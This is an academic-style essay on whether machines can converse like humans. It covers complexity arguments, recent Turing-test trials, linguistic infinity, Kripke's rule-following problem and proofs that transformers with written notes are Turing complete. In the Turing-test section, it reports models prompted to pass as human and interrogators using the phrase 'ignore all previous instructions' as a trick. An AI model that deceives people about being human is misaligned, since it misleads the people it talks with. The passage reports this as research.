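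Landgrebe and Smith give simple examples of unstated meaning. In "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", a reader has to know something about the two fish to see that "it" is the salmon. If the next sentence is "But the otter caught it because it was slow", the salmon is now the slow one. They thought machines would struggle even with single remarks like these, before any conversation began.

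Landgrebe and Smith describe a conversation between Mary and Jack to show that dialogue doesn't fit known models. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by going back to the third. It also reminds him of an experience Mary doesn't know about, and he replies by talking about that experience. His reply makes sense to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such replies "erratic". They say that dialogue lacks the Markov property, which a process has if the probability of its next state depends only on its present state.

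They then argue that the available methods can't model dialogue. Differential equations describe how a small number of quantities change together, but dialogue involves far too many. The standard models of random processes, such as those used for share prices, assume that each change is independent of the past and that the statistics stay the same over time. Neural networks had done well at predicting road traffic and electricity use, but those patterns repeat, unlike the ones in dialogue. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to increase its score, works for games like Go because a computer can calculate the score, but a conversation has no score to calculate.

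Landgrebe and Smith's Markov objection holds if the present state is only the last remark, and a table that listed only last remarks would fail for the same reason. If the present state is the whole conversation so far, it includes the third round, and the objection no longer applies. Block's table uses the whole conversation so far, and language models also take it as input, up to some maximum length.

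Jack's reply draws on a private memory, so nobody could predict it from the conversation alone. But a machine in Jack's place doesn't have to give the same reply. It can mention a different experience, even an invented one, as long as it fits what Mary said.

The word "erratic" is also a problem. Landgrebe and Smith compare an utterance to the splitting of a single atomic nucleus, which they call purely random and unrelated to anything before it. But Jack's reply is closely related to what Mary said. Physicists also have a mathematical model of radioactive decay, which the same paper uses as an example of what differential equations can handle. The model gives the probability that a nucleus will split in a given period, though it doesn't predict when any one nucleus will split. A list of possible replies with a probability for each would be a model of dialogue in the same sense.

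### What makes a system complex

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on the physics of complex systems. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists the seven properties they attribute to such systems. Three of these properties matter most for dialogue.

A driven system has a steady supply of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium. A pan of soup keeps churning over a flame, but cools to room temperature and stays there once it is taken off. The brain is driven by energy from food, so it doesn't settle into an equilibrium that would make it easy to describe.

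Because dialogue depends on context, the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, along with the states the system can be in. For example, three people may join two others talking at a party, and one of the newcomers may raise a subject that neither of the first two had thought of. Statistics gathered from the earlier conversation may then not help predict the later one.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the sequence runs 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then repeats. The gap between this sequence and one that starts from 0.2001 doubles at each step. After twelve steps, the first sequence is back at 0.2 and the second is at 0.6096. Someone who measured the starting number to only three decimal places could not tell which to expect.

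The other four properties are that a system's elements and boundaries change over time, that different kinds of element interact in different ways, that several of the basic physical forces act at once, and that averaging over the system's possible states doesn't predict its path. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain has all seven. They argue that engineers can reproduce a system's behaviour only with a model that predicts it well enough, and that no such model of a complex system is possible.

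The doubling example shows why this doesn't make dialogue uncomputable. Its rule is chaotic, but a child could carry it out, and a computer that starts from exactly 0.2001 will get every later number right. Chaos makes it hard to forecast a system we can't measure perfectly, while drivenness and context-dependence make it hard to learn about a system's future from records of its past. These are serious obstacles to predicting what Jack will say next Tuesday, but they don't show that no procedure could produce a sensible reply to Mary.

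### Rapaport's and Simon's objections

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the argument leaves out a premise. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he points out that Landgrebe and Smith say complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To conclude that machines will never master dialogue, they would also have to prove that no other type could exist, and they don't try to. The 2019 paper has the same gap. It says that only two explicit methods exist for modelling processes over time, but a footnote limits this claim to currently available mathematics and physics.

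Rapaport also doubts that their survey of known methods is complete. The book says there are three types of mathematical logic that a Turing machine can compute, and he names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for forty years. He finds the definition of a complex system nearly circular. If a complex system is defined as one we can't model well enough to predict reliably, calling the brain complex assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

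Rapaport's most useful distinction is between simulation and emulation. One system simulates another if it computes the same function by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. A person who looks up 47 + 38 in a table simulates someone who adds by carrying, but doesn't emulate them. Landgrebe and Smith say that human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the brain. But simulation is enough for holding a conversation. Rapaport adds that the simulation needn't be perfect, since people often misunderstand each other and we still consider them able to converse.

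In a related argument, Simon points out that meteorologists can't predict to the minute and square mile when and where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, a machine might be unable to copy any particular person and still be a new speaker with human-level ability.

He also questions whether complexity is beyond a computer's reach. The Game of Life, a simple program in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules, produces very complicated patterns. Neural networks have some of the seven properties during training. Researchers also disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

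Simon finds a different weakness in the idea that people cope with complex surroundings and machines can't. If coping with a hurricane means predicting it exactly, people don't cope. If it means getting by with rough approximations, computer models already help us do that.

In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith said that perfection plays no role in their argument. In their view, mathematics can't adequately model even a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and deals with it without trial and error. They accepted that Simon had found a flaw in the argument about coping, but denied that their book makes that argument. On the Game of Life, they said that a program's output can resemble a complex system's to some extent without the program being a complex system. They said the same about ChatGPT, and added that it can respond only to prompts about matters its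 training material covers.

The reply about resemblance considerably weakens the original claim that no machine could emulate how people behave in conversation, because emulation requires only resemblance. If a program's replies were as good as a person's, that claim would be false whether or not the program was a complex system. The statement about training material is also hard to reconcile with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, which can't have been in the model's training material because nobody had found it yet.

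None of their premises supports the claim that no function matches human dialogue. They accept that every part of the brain obeys the laws of nature, and even describe such systems as deterministic. They say that no Turing machine could master dialogue, but the table refutes this for conversations of limited length. For conversations of unlimited length, they would need a proof like Turing's for the printing problem, and a survey of existing methods does not provide one. Their premises do support an engineering prediction that experiments can test, namely that the methods they examined would not produce a convincing speaker.

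### What recent Turing tests show

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run the best-known Turing test trials. In the earlier one, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine and then said which it was. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 per cent.

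The later trial used Turing's own arrangement, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare the two directly. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as the human witness. The interrogator saw both typed conversations side by side and after five minutes had to say which witness was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

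Some models received background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would win half its games.

| Machine | Persona | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
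| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups picked it as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person. ELIZA's poor result shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

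The persona made a large difference, and so did the interrogators' methods. In 61 per cent of games the interrogators made small talk, which didn't help them much. They did best when they said something strange or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did. Trained interrogators with more time might well have identified the machine more often.

Interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and only 64 per cent of the time even without it. Turing predicted that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes, and this has come true about 25 years late. Jones and Bergen compared their machines with chance, but Turing's test used a different standard, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out. Turing began with a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether interrogators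 would be wrong just as often when a machine took the man's place.

A Finnish trial tested whether a less widely spoken language would make the machine easier to detect. Its organisers had predicted that judges would do better than chance. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they report that 17 of the 36 final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With only 33 definite verdicts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so the trial does not show that judges were only guessing. But the results give no sign of the advantage the organisers expected.

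These results count directly against Descartes, who said that no machine could vary its words to suit what people said to it. They count less decisively against Landgrebe and Smith, who had already rejected Turing's test as a criterion of general intelligence and can say that a few minutes of typing is not dialogue "in its full generality". But Landgrebe and Smith also said that machines would struggle to interpret single remarks and that nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a convincing speaker. If they were right, both problems should have been apparent within five minutes. Carchidi's argument is unaffected, since he had already granted that machines might pass.

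Speech is a harder test than writing, and Landgrebe and Smith stress that people also interpret tone, pauses, gestures and facial expressions. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and talk, and found that human judges were right about 84 per cent of dialogues between a person and a machine but only about 70 per cent of those between two people, so they quite often mistook people for machines. The systems available at the beginning of 2026 were therefore much easier to detect by voice than GPT-4.5 had been in writing. This fits what Landgrebe and Smith would expect, although the judges were still wrong about roughly one in six dialogues with machines.

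## Finite speakers and unbounded working memory

A table of replies is finite only if conversations have a maximum length. Real conversations do, since people get tired and have limited lifespans. Yet most linguists say that English speakers know a language with infinitely many sentences.

English seems to have no longest sentence. We can turn "The soup is cold" into "Maria says the soup is cold", and then into "Tom thinks Maria says the soup is cold". Adding another clause this way never makes the sentence ungrammatical. A speaker can't have learned infinitely many sentences one by one, so linguists conclude that the speaker has learned a finite set of rules that covers them all.

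Miller and Chomsky (1963), in *Finitary Models of Language Users*, quickly dismiss a machine that lists the grammatical sentences it is given, because people constantly produce and understand new ones. They spend longer on a machine that selects each word based on the few words before it. Using the previous four words, it produces text like "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms".

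Looking back four words isn't enough for ordinary English. One of Miller and Chomsky's examples begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house" and reaches its main verb, "are", only at the seventeenth word. The verb must agree with "people", the second word, so the machine must look back 15 words. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>45</sup> strings of that length, and the machine must learn what is likely to follow each one. Miller and Chomsky then simplify the task by supposing that the machine learns only patterns of word types, with about four types possible at each point. A child would still have to learn 4<sup>15</sup>, or about 10<sup>9</sup>, numbers in a childhood of 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, at a rate of about ten per second.

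Miller and Chomsky counted a separate number for each string, so their argument works against a stored list of contexts but not against every machine that learns from statistics. Language models also predict the next word, and many have far more than 10<sup>9</sup> adjustable numbers, but they use the same numbers for every string. What a model learns from one sentence therefore affects how it handles millions of others.

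### Competence and performance

Speakers can know rules that cover sentences of any length and still be unable to understand sentences of any length. Miller and Chomsky compare them to someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but still can't do many sums in their head. Linguists use "competence" for what a speaker knows about the language, and "performance" for what the speaker does with that knowledge, given limited memory, attention and time.

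To explain why the distinction matters, Miller and Chomsky describe two machines. The first stores all the rules of a grammar but has so little working space that it can understand only some of the sentences the rules allow. An engineer builds the second to understand exactly those sentences. The two machines behave identically until someone gives them more memory. The first can then understand more sentences without further teaching, but the engineer would have to redesign the second. Miller and Chomsky think that only the first machine is a good model of a person, because people can understand more when they have memory aids such as paper.

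### Keeping track of nested clauses

The sentence "The dogs that the cat that the girl feeds chases bark" is grammatical but very hard to follow. It means that the girl feeds the cat, the cat chases the dogs, and the dogs bark. The three subjects come first, and their verbs follow in reverse order. Each verb has to agree with its own subject, so "girl" takes "feeds," "cat" takes "chases" and "dogs" takes "bark."

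Each of the three subjects can be singular or plural, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, each needing a different series of verbs. As with the runs of As and Bs, a finite automaton in the same state after two different patterns would accept the same verbs after both, which would be wrong for at least one of them. It therefore needs at least eight states when it reaches the verbs, and at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> with *d* clauses.

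Now give a machine a stack, which is a column of cells where it can write, read or erase only the latest mark. It needs three rules:

1. At each subject, write S for singular or P for plural in the next cell.
2. At each verb, compare it with the latest mark. If they agree, erase the mark, and if not, reject the sentence.
3. At the end, accept the sentence if no marks are left.

For "the dogs", "the cat" and "the girl", the machine writes P, S and S. It erases one S at "feeds", the other S at "chases" and the P at "bark". It needs at most one cell per clause.

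| Nested clauses | Cases a finite automaton must tell apart | Cells needed on the stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 100 |

A finite table is enough for any one row. For three clauses, it would have eight lines, each pairing a pattern of subjects with the right pattern of verbs. A stack limited to *d* cells is also no more powerful than a finite automaton, because it can hold only 2<sup>*d*</sup> different patterns of S and P when full. With scratch memory, the same three rules cover every row, which no finite automaton can do when the number of clauses is unlimited.

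Turing's human clerk uses scratch paper in much the same way. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. But because the digits stay on the paper, the clerk can compare the numbers by ticking off their digits one by one, which works for numbers of any length.

A listener has to keep up with the speaker and has no paper to work on. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind...*, include real time among the things Turing's model leaves out, though they accept that adding it doesn't change which functions a machine can compute. The need to keep up in real time helps explain why people can add fifty-digit numbers on paper but get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses. Language models can write notes as they go, and researchers have proved theorems about what those notes add.

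### The case that human parsing is finite-state

Some researchers take people's trouble with nested clauses as evidence that human parsing, working out a sentence's structure, is finite-state. One of them, the computer scientist Kenneth Church (not Alonzo Church of the Church–Turing thesis), gives the example "The rat the cat the dog chased bit ate the cheese" in *On Parsing Strategies and Closure*. He accepts that English grammar allows such sentences, but people find them unacceptable. He argues that only limited memory can explain why nobody accepts a sentence with clauses nested twenty deep.

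A sentence that begins "This is the dog that chased the cat that ran after the rat" can go on for as long as one likes without overloading memory, because the listener can finish with the dog before getting to the rat. Church wrote a parser called YAP that uses this fact. It has a stack of limited size and clears away phrases it no longer needs, so deeply nested sentences fill the stack but long ones of this kind don't.

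He also uses evidence about how people interpret repeated names. In "John told the teacher John threw the first punch", most people take the two Johns to be different people. When more clauses and names separate the two mentions, people become less sure, as we would expect if they were running out of memory.

Church keeps competence as an ideal that the real parser only approximates. In a footnote, he says that Chomsky and the linguist Howard Lasnik each suggested to him that a speaker's competence might define an uncomputable set of sentences. In that case, he thought, a finite parser would be unlikely to have any natural connection with that competence.

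In *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, Christiansen (1994) wants to abandon the distinction between competence and performance. He cites experiments in which people judged sentences with three nested clauses ungrammatical and read them aloud as if they were lists of unrelated phrases. Experimenters found a similar pattern in German. Such sentences can be as short as six words. For example, "Boys girls cats bite see fall" means that cats bite the girls, the girls see the boys, and the boys fall.

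Christiansen complains that linguists use evidence selectively. They build grammars from people's judgements about which sentences are grammatical, but when people reject a sentence the grammar allows, linguists blame performance and keep the grammar. He prefers a model that has people's limits from the start, and he trained neural networks that handled nested sentences comparably to people.

The usual reply is that people do better with practice, or with pencil and paper, so they must already have known the rules. Christiansen answers that this improvement takes conscious effort, whereas we normally understand speech without trying. People may be solving the sentence as a puzzle, using general reasoning and what they learned about grammar at school. He also points to a 1964 experiment by Miller and Stephen Isard, in which people repeatedly tried to recall strings of words. Between the first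 and fifth attempts, their recall of random strings improved by about 100 per cent, three times as much as their recall of nested sentences. Random strings have no grammar to know, so improvement with practice need not reflect prior knowledge of rules.

That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because remembering a string isn't the same as working out what it means. Someone with a pencil can link "girls" to "see" and "boys" to "fall", and do the same for a sentence with five or ten clauses, but a random string has no correct links to find. Christiansen may well be right that people do this by reasoning rather than ordinary parsing. In that case, the person with the pencil has the unbounded rule, and the parser has only a small finite part of it.

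Miller and Chomsky's machine with all the rules and very little memory would fail on the same sentences as a machine that never had the rules, so we can't tell the two apart from their failures alone. We have to see what happens when they get more memory.

### Are there infinitely many sentences?

The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz doubt that anyone has shown that languages are infinite. Nefdt (2024), in *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics*, explains their objection to the argument that one can always make a sentence longer. The argument treats sentences like whole numbers, each of which has a successor, but for numbers this is an axiom. Nobody has observed that every English sentence has a longer successor, and assuming so already presupposes that English is infinite.

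Our best grammars have no limit, but that doesn't prove that languages have none. In *Just how big are natural languages?*, Langendoen (2010) agrees with Pullum and Scholz that a grammar is a model of a language, and that someone would have to show that the model doesn't allow too much. His agreement is surprising because he and Paul Postal had argued in 1984 that languages have more sentences than there are whole numbers.

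Linguists call a rule *recursive* if it can apply again to its own results, like the rule that puts "Tom thinks" in front of a sentence. *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010) criticizes linguists for circular reasoning about recursion. They say that languages are infinite because their rules are recursive, and that the rules must be recursive because languages are infinite. Recursive rules don't even guarantee an infinite output. Pullum and Scholz constructed a small grammar whose vocabulary lets its recursive rule apply only once.

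Pullum, in *Theorizing About the Syntax of Human Language*, prefers grammars that consist of true statements about sentences, such as "every verb agrees with its subject". This statement applies to sentences with two clauses and to sentences with two hundred. It can be true whether a language has a thousand sentences or infinitely many, so a linguist who writes such a grammar doesn't need to decide whether the language is finite.

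Defenders of infinity have several replies. Nefdt reports the linguist Riny Huybregts's reply that a speaker's rules may generate infinitely many sentences even if the speaker produces only some of them. In *Resolving the infinitude controversy*, Kornai (2014) thinks a simple inductive argument shows that languages have infinitely many sentences, although he accepts that a few languages, such as Dyirbal and Pirahã, seem to have no recursive devices. Luuk and Luuk, in *Natural language*, are more skeptical and suggest that the infinity rests on our ability to imagine embedding going on forever. Langendoen thinks the question is still open and that the answer may differ between languages, depending on what their speakers need to say.

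Even if English had a longest sentence, no finite list of conversation histories could cover conversations of unlimited length. Two people who can say only "Yes", "No" and "Why?" could have infinitely many different conversations if there were no limit on how long they could talk.

### Tests with no time limit

Block's table machine can converse only for a limited time, whether an hour or a century. Block considers the objection that a proper Turing test would have no fixed length, and replies that people have a limit too. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred. Even if medicine ended aging, people would still die in accidents, and programmers could make a table that lasted as long as the median person.

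Block's imagined opponent then appeals to the linguists' idea of competence. If we ignore boredom, distraction, limited memory and death, people can presumably keep up a conversation of any length, unlike the table. Block agrees, because he thinks this argument supports his own view. To say what we are ignoring, we have to separate the mechanisms that process language from memory, motives and emotions, and then say what those mechanisms would do with unlimited memory. A behaviourist, who wants to define intelligence by behaviour alone, can't appeal to internal mechanisms in this way. Block adds that memory and language processing may be so mixed up that it makes no sense to imagine the same processing with more memory.

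The opponent could try ignoring only death from natural causes. Block answers that if people can't erase old memories, someone who lived long enough would eventually run out of memory and be unable to hold a conversation. But a being that went senile after two hundred years could still have been intelligent before that.

Even if people can erase memories, they can store only a limited amount at once. Block supposes that a person can remember at most two hundred years of conversation. The programmers might then be able to join the ends of their strings to the beginnings after a thousand years, so that the machine could loop forever. A being with a much better memory would find the machine unbearably repetitive, but Block says it would find us just as repetitive.

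The programmers would have to join the strings carefully, because a person who has talked for a thousand years still remembers the last two hundred. A simpler design would list every possible state of the person's memory, giving a reply and the next state for each combination of state and remark. This is a finite automaton, and it could keep replying forever. So Block is right that even an endless test needn't distinguish a finite table from a person, as long as the person's memory is finite and they have nothing to write on.

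Someone who keeps a diary can look up what you told them three hundred years ago, which no machine with a fixed number of states could do for a conversation that never ends. Because paper is outside the head, a behaviourist could define intelligence as the capacity to keep replying sensibly with an endless supply of it, without mentioning inner mechanisms, though we would still have to imagine that the person never dies. Block describes another machine that would meet this definition. Its programmers never see the questions, but they keep adding to the strings during the test. The machine has no limit, and Block thinks it is no more intelligent than his original machine.

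### Plus and quus

Miller and Chomsky credit speakers with rules that cover more cases than the speakers will ever encounter. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asks what could make it true that a person is following one such rule and not another, a problem he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that you have always used "+" to mean not addition but *quus*:

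- if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* is 5.

Every sum you have done fits quus and addition equally well. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. You have probably added numbers larger than 57, but you have done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always choose a bigger number.

The sceptic knows this suggestion is crazy, but challenges you to find some fact about you that makes it false. You might say that you learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting them. But perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the usual total unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case it gives 5.

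A more promising reply appeals to dispositions. You meant addition because you were disposed to say 125 if anyone asked, even though nobody had. Kripke has three objections to this:

1. Your dispositions are finite as well. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you had finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum.
2. People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means addition and gets it wrong. If dispositions settled the matter, that person would mean some other function and get it right.
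3. What you mean by "+" determines what you *should* say, and a disposition is only a fact about what you would say.

Those who explain meaning by dispositions can idealise, as linguists do, and say that you would give the right sum for any two numbers if you had enough memory, lived long enough and made no slips. Kripke answers that nobody knows what would happen if we stuffed your brain with enough extra matter to hold very large numbers, and that you might go mad. We could stipulate that your enlarged brain would still carry out what you meant by "+", but that would assume you meant addition, which is what we were trying to explain.

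In *A Theory of Content* (1990), the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that scientists idealise like this all the time. The ideal gas laws describe molecules and containers that couldn't exist, and physicists don't have to know what would happen if they did. Fodor is right that we can ignore limits without knowing everything about a world that lacks them. But physicists have reasons for treating some effects as part of the law and others as interference, and we would need similar reasons for treating your failures with long numbers as interference.

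Those reasons could come from how you do sums. If you carry digit by digit, you repeat the same few steps in every column. You would need an extra step to compute quus, checking whether either number had reached 57, and psychologists might find that you have no such step. Block says we need this kind of claim about inner mechanisms when we idealise.

Appealing to the procedure you follow wouldn't satisfy Kripke. He argues that a calculating machine's parts can melt or slip, and that we can call a result a malfunction only if we already know what the designer intended. Likewise, we can identify your procedure only if we can tell when you are following it and when you have made a mistake. This problem is less damaging than Kripke suggests, because the facts about your procedure still make many strange functions very poor explanations of what you do. But those facts don't determine what you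 ought to say, so his third objection stands.

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about you alone makes it true that you mean addition. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree often enough with everyone else's.

The problem arises even for a finite table. A table of all the sums of numbers below 100 would include 68 + 57, but what someone has done so far doesn't determine the entries they haven't reached.

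The finiteness of human behavior also limits what anyone could learn about computability by observing people. Addition and quus are both computable, but the same sums fit uncomputable functions too. One such function agrees with addition for every pair of numbers that anyone will ever add. For any other pair, *x* and *y*, it gives 1 if Turing machine number *x* in some standard list ever prints a 0, and 0 otherwise. Nobody could distinguish this function from addition using a record of people's sums. Likewise, nobody could show from a record of conversations that people's use of language follows an uncomputable function, or that it would keep following a computable one if conversations never had to end. Anyone who claims either needs a theory of how people produce their replies.

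## Language models that write notes to themselves

Nobody has a complete theory of how people produce replies, but we know the arithmetic a language model performs because engineers specified every step. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which each new token depends on a weighted mixture of the tokens before it. The number of tokens a model can read at once, called its window, is limited, and so is the number of digits it stores for each internal number, called its precision.

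If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 4,096, there are 50,000<sup>4,096</sup>, or about 10<sup>19,247</sup>, ways to fill the window. The model gives every token a probability of coming next, and if the software always picks the most likely one, each full window leads to exactly one next token. The model therefore computes a finite function, though a table listing all its inputs and outputs would be even longer than McDermott's. If the software picks tokens at random, the window still determines the probabilities.

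A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write the model as a function *f*(*p*) → *a*, from a prompt to an answer. When a chatbot seems to remember your name, the software around it has put the earlier conversation into the new prompt. If the conversation is too long for the context window, the software has to leave some of it out. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model is equivalent to a finite automaton if it reads strings of limited length and always picks the same token after the same string. Training therefore cannot enable such a model to match As with Bs in strings of every length.

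But a model can use what it has already written, because the software adds each new token to the text and gives the text back to the model. Users can take advantage of this by asking for intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Van Duijn and colleagues report that it raised one model's score on a set of school maths problems from 16 to 47 per cent.

### A Turing machine run in text

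Text can serve as a tape. For example, a machine can use it to check whether a run of As comes before an equally long run of Bs. The machine crosses out an A by making it lower case, moves right to the next B, crosses that out too, and goes back for another A.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | right | 2 |
| 1 | b | b | right | 4 |
| 2 | A or b | the same letter | right | 2 |
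| 2 | B | b | left | 3 |
| 3 | A or b | the same letter | left | 3 |
| 3 | a | a | right | 1 |
| 4 | b | b | right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | nothing | stops | accepts |

If no rule applies, the machine rejects the string. We can write the whole situation as a line of text by putting the number of the state just before the letter the machine is reading. Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) use a similar format in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*. For AABB, the run goes:

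1AABB → a2ABB → aA2BB → a3AbB → 3aAbB → a1AbB → aa2bB → aab2B → aa3bb → a3abb → aa1bb → aab4b → aabb4 → accept

To produce each line, a model only has to copy the previous line, move the state number and change at most one letter. It never has to count the As, because the text records them. The same rules work for a string of any length, as long as there is room to write it.

A model can't erase its text, so it has to write a new line for every move. With a hundred As and a hundred Bs, the machine makes 20,200 moves and each line has 201 characters, so the model writes about four million characters. But it needs only the rules and the latest line, so if software deletes the older lines, a window of a few hundred characters is enough. Computer scientists say that the number of moves is the *time* a computation takes and the number of squares it uses is its *space*.

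*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes models that pass on their internal numbers as notes, without turning them into text. In its example, a written token carries about 15 bits, while a set of 2,560 internal numbers carries 40,960 bits. A model with room for a fixed number of these larger notes is still a finite automaton.

### The first proofs

A system is *Turing complete* if it can compute everything that Turing machines can. In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues published a proof that transformers are Turing complete, followed by a fuller version in 2021. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines*, by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), list the conditions for this result. The transformer must write intermediate steps, have numbers that mark each token's position, and use "average-hard" attention, which puts all its weight on the earlier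 token with the highest score, or divides it equally between tokens that tie. Real models instead use *softmax* attention, which gives every token some weight. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, add that the proof needs unlimited precision and a window that grows with the text.

Schuurmans instead used an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM, without changing its 540 billion parameters. He had it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine whose rules are on its tape.

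A small program outside the model stores each square of the tape under a number. For each move, it fetches the prompt for the current state, inserts the symbol on the current square and sends the result to the model. The model replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next prompt, and the program follows these instructions. Schuurmans limited the program to what a finite automaton can do, so that it couldn't be doing the computation by itself.

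The proof then consisted of checking 29 cases, since one of the 15 states does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. The model got all 29 right, though Schuurmans calls its behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

The proof requires so little of the model that a card with 29 lines could replace all 540 billion parameters and the system would still be universal.

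In a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and colleagues did without the separate store. The model reads from the front of a long text and adds to its end, so the text works like a circular queue. Cui and colleagues explain that whether the system is universal depends on how many tokens the model may add at each step. If it adds at most one for each token it removes, the text never gets longer than the original input, but if it may add two, the text can grow without limit and the system is universal.

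### Proofs with realistic numbers

More recent work has tried to remove the unrealistic assumptions. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) fix both the precision and the number of parameters, and let only the window grow. Their transformer also uses its text as a queue. They prove that with a window of about *s* tokens it can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with about *s* squares of tape. The window therefore only has to be as large as the space a computation uses, which can be far smaller than the number of steps it takes. The simulation can be slow, because one move of the Turing machine can take about *s* tokens. The proof also uses average-hard attention.

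A single such transformer can compute any computable function, if the prompt describes the function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) had already proved a similar result, but it warns that real context windows are limited and that the existence of a suitable transformer doesn't show that training would produce one.

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied transformers with ordinary attention, which uses softmax. Softmax is good at counting but bad at finding a particular square on a tape, so they used a machine with counters instead of a Turing machine's tape. To test whether a string contains an even number of As, for instance, the machine repeatedly subtracts two from the number of As. The transformer writes a token for each subtraction and calculates the counter's value as the number of As minus two for each of these tokens. With six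 As and two such tokens, the counter is at two.

This works for every computable problem only if the transformer also has information about how far apart tokens are. Without it, the transformers that Jiang and colleagues studied can't recognize palindromes of every length. They also trained small models on strings of up to 100 symbols, in tasks such as recognizing prime numbers in binary. On longer strings, up to 300 symbols, the models with the distance information scored 100 per cent and those without it scored at most 0.4 per cent.

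Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, combine softmax with the kind of rounding that real models use. This requires a larger model for longer computations, but its size grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps roughly doubles the number of layers. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for context windows of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens.

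| Proof | Attention | Precision | Window must hold | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | average-hard | unlimited | input and all notes | fixed size |
| Li and Wang | average-hard | fixed | space used | fixed size |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | grows with time | input and all notes | fixed size |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, all notes kept | softmax | grows extremely slowly | input and all notes | grows with log of time |
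| Brösamle and Eckstein, notes summarized | softmax | grows extremely slowly | space used | grows with log of space |

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by trial and error. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the notes became too long. Making those models bigger helped, but doubling their precision made almost no difference. This fits their theorem better than the earlier ones, which suggest that more precision would help.

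### One machine or a family of machines

In every row of the table, the window, the precision or the model can grow. Cui and colleagues object that such proofs describe a family of models, with a bigger one for each longer input. They compare this to circuits, where having a suitable circuit for each input length doesn't make any one circuit universal.

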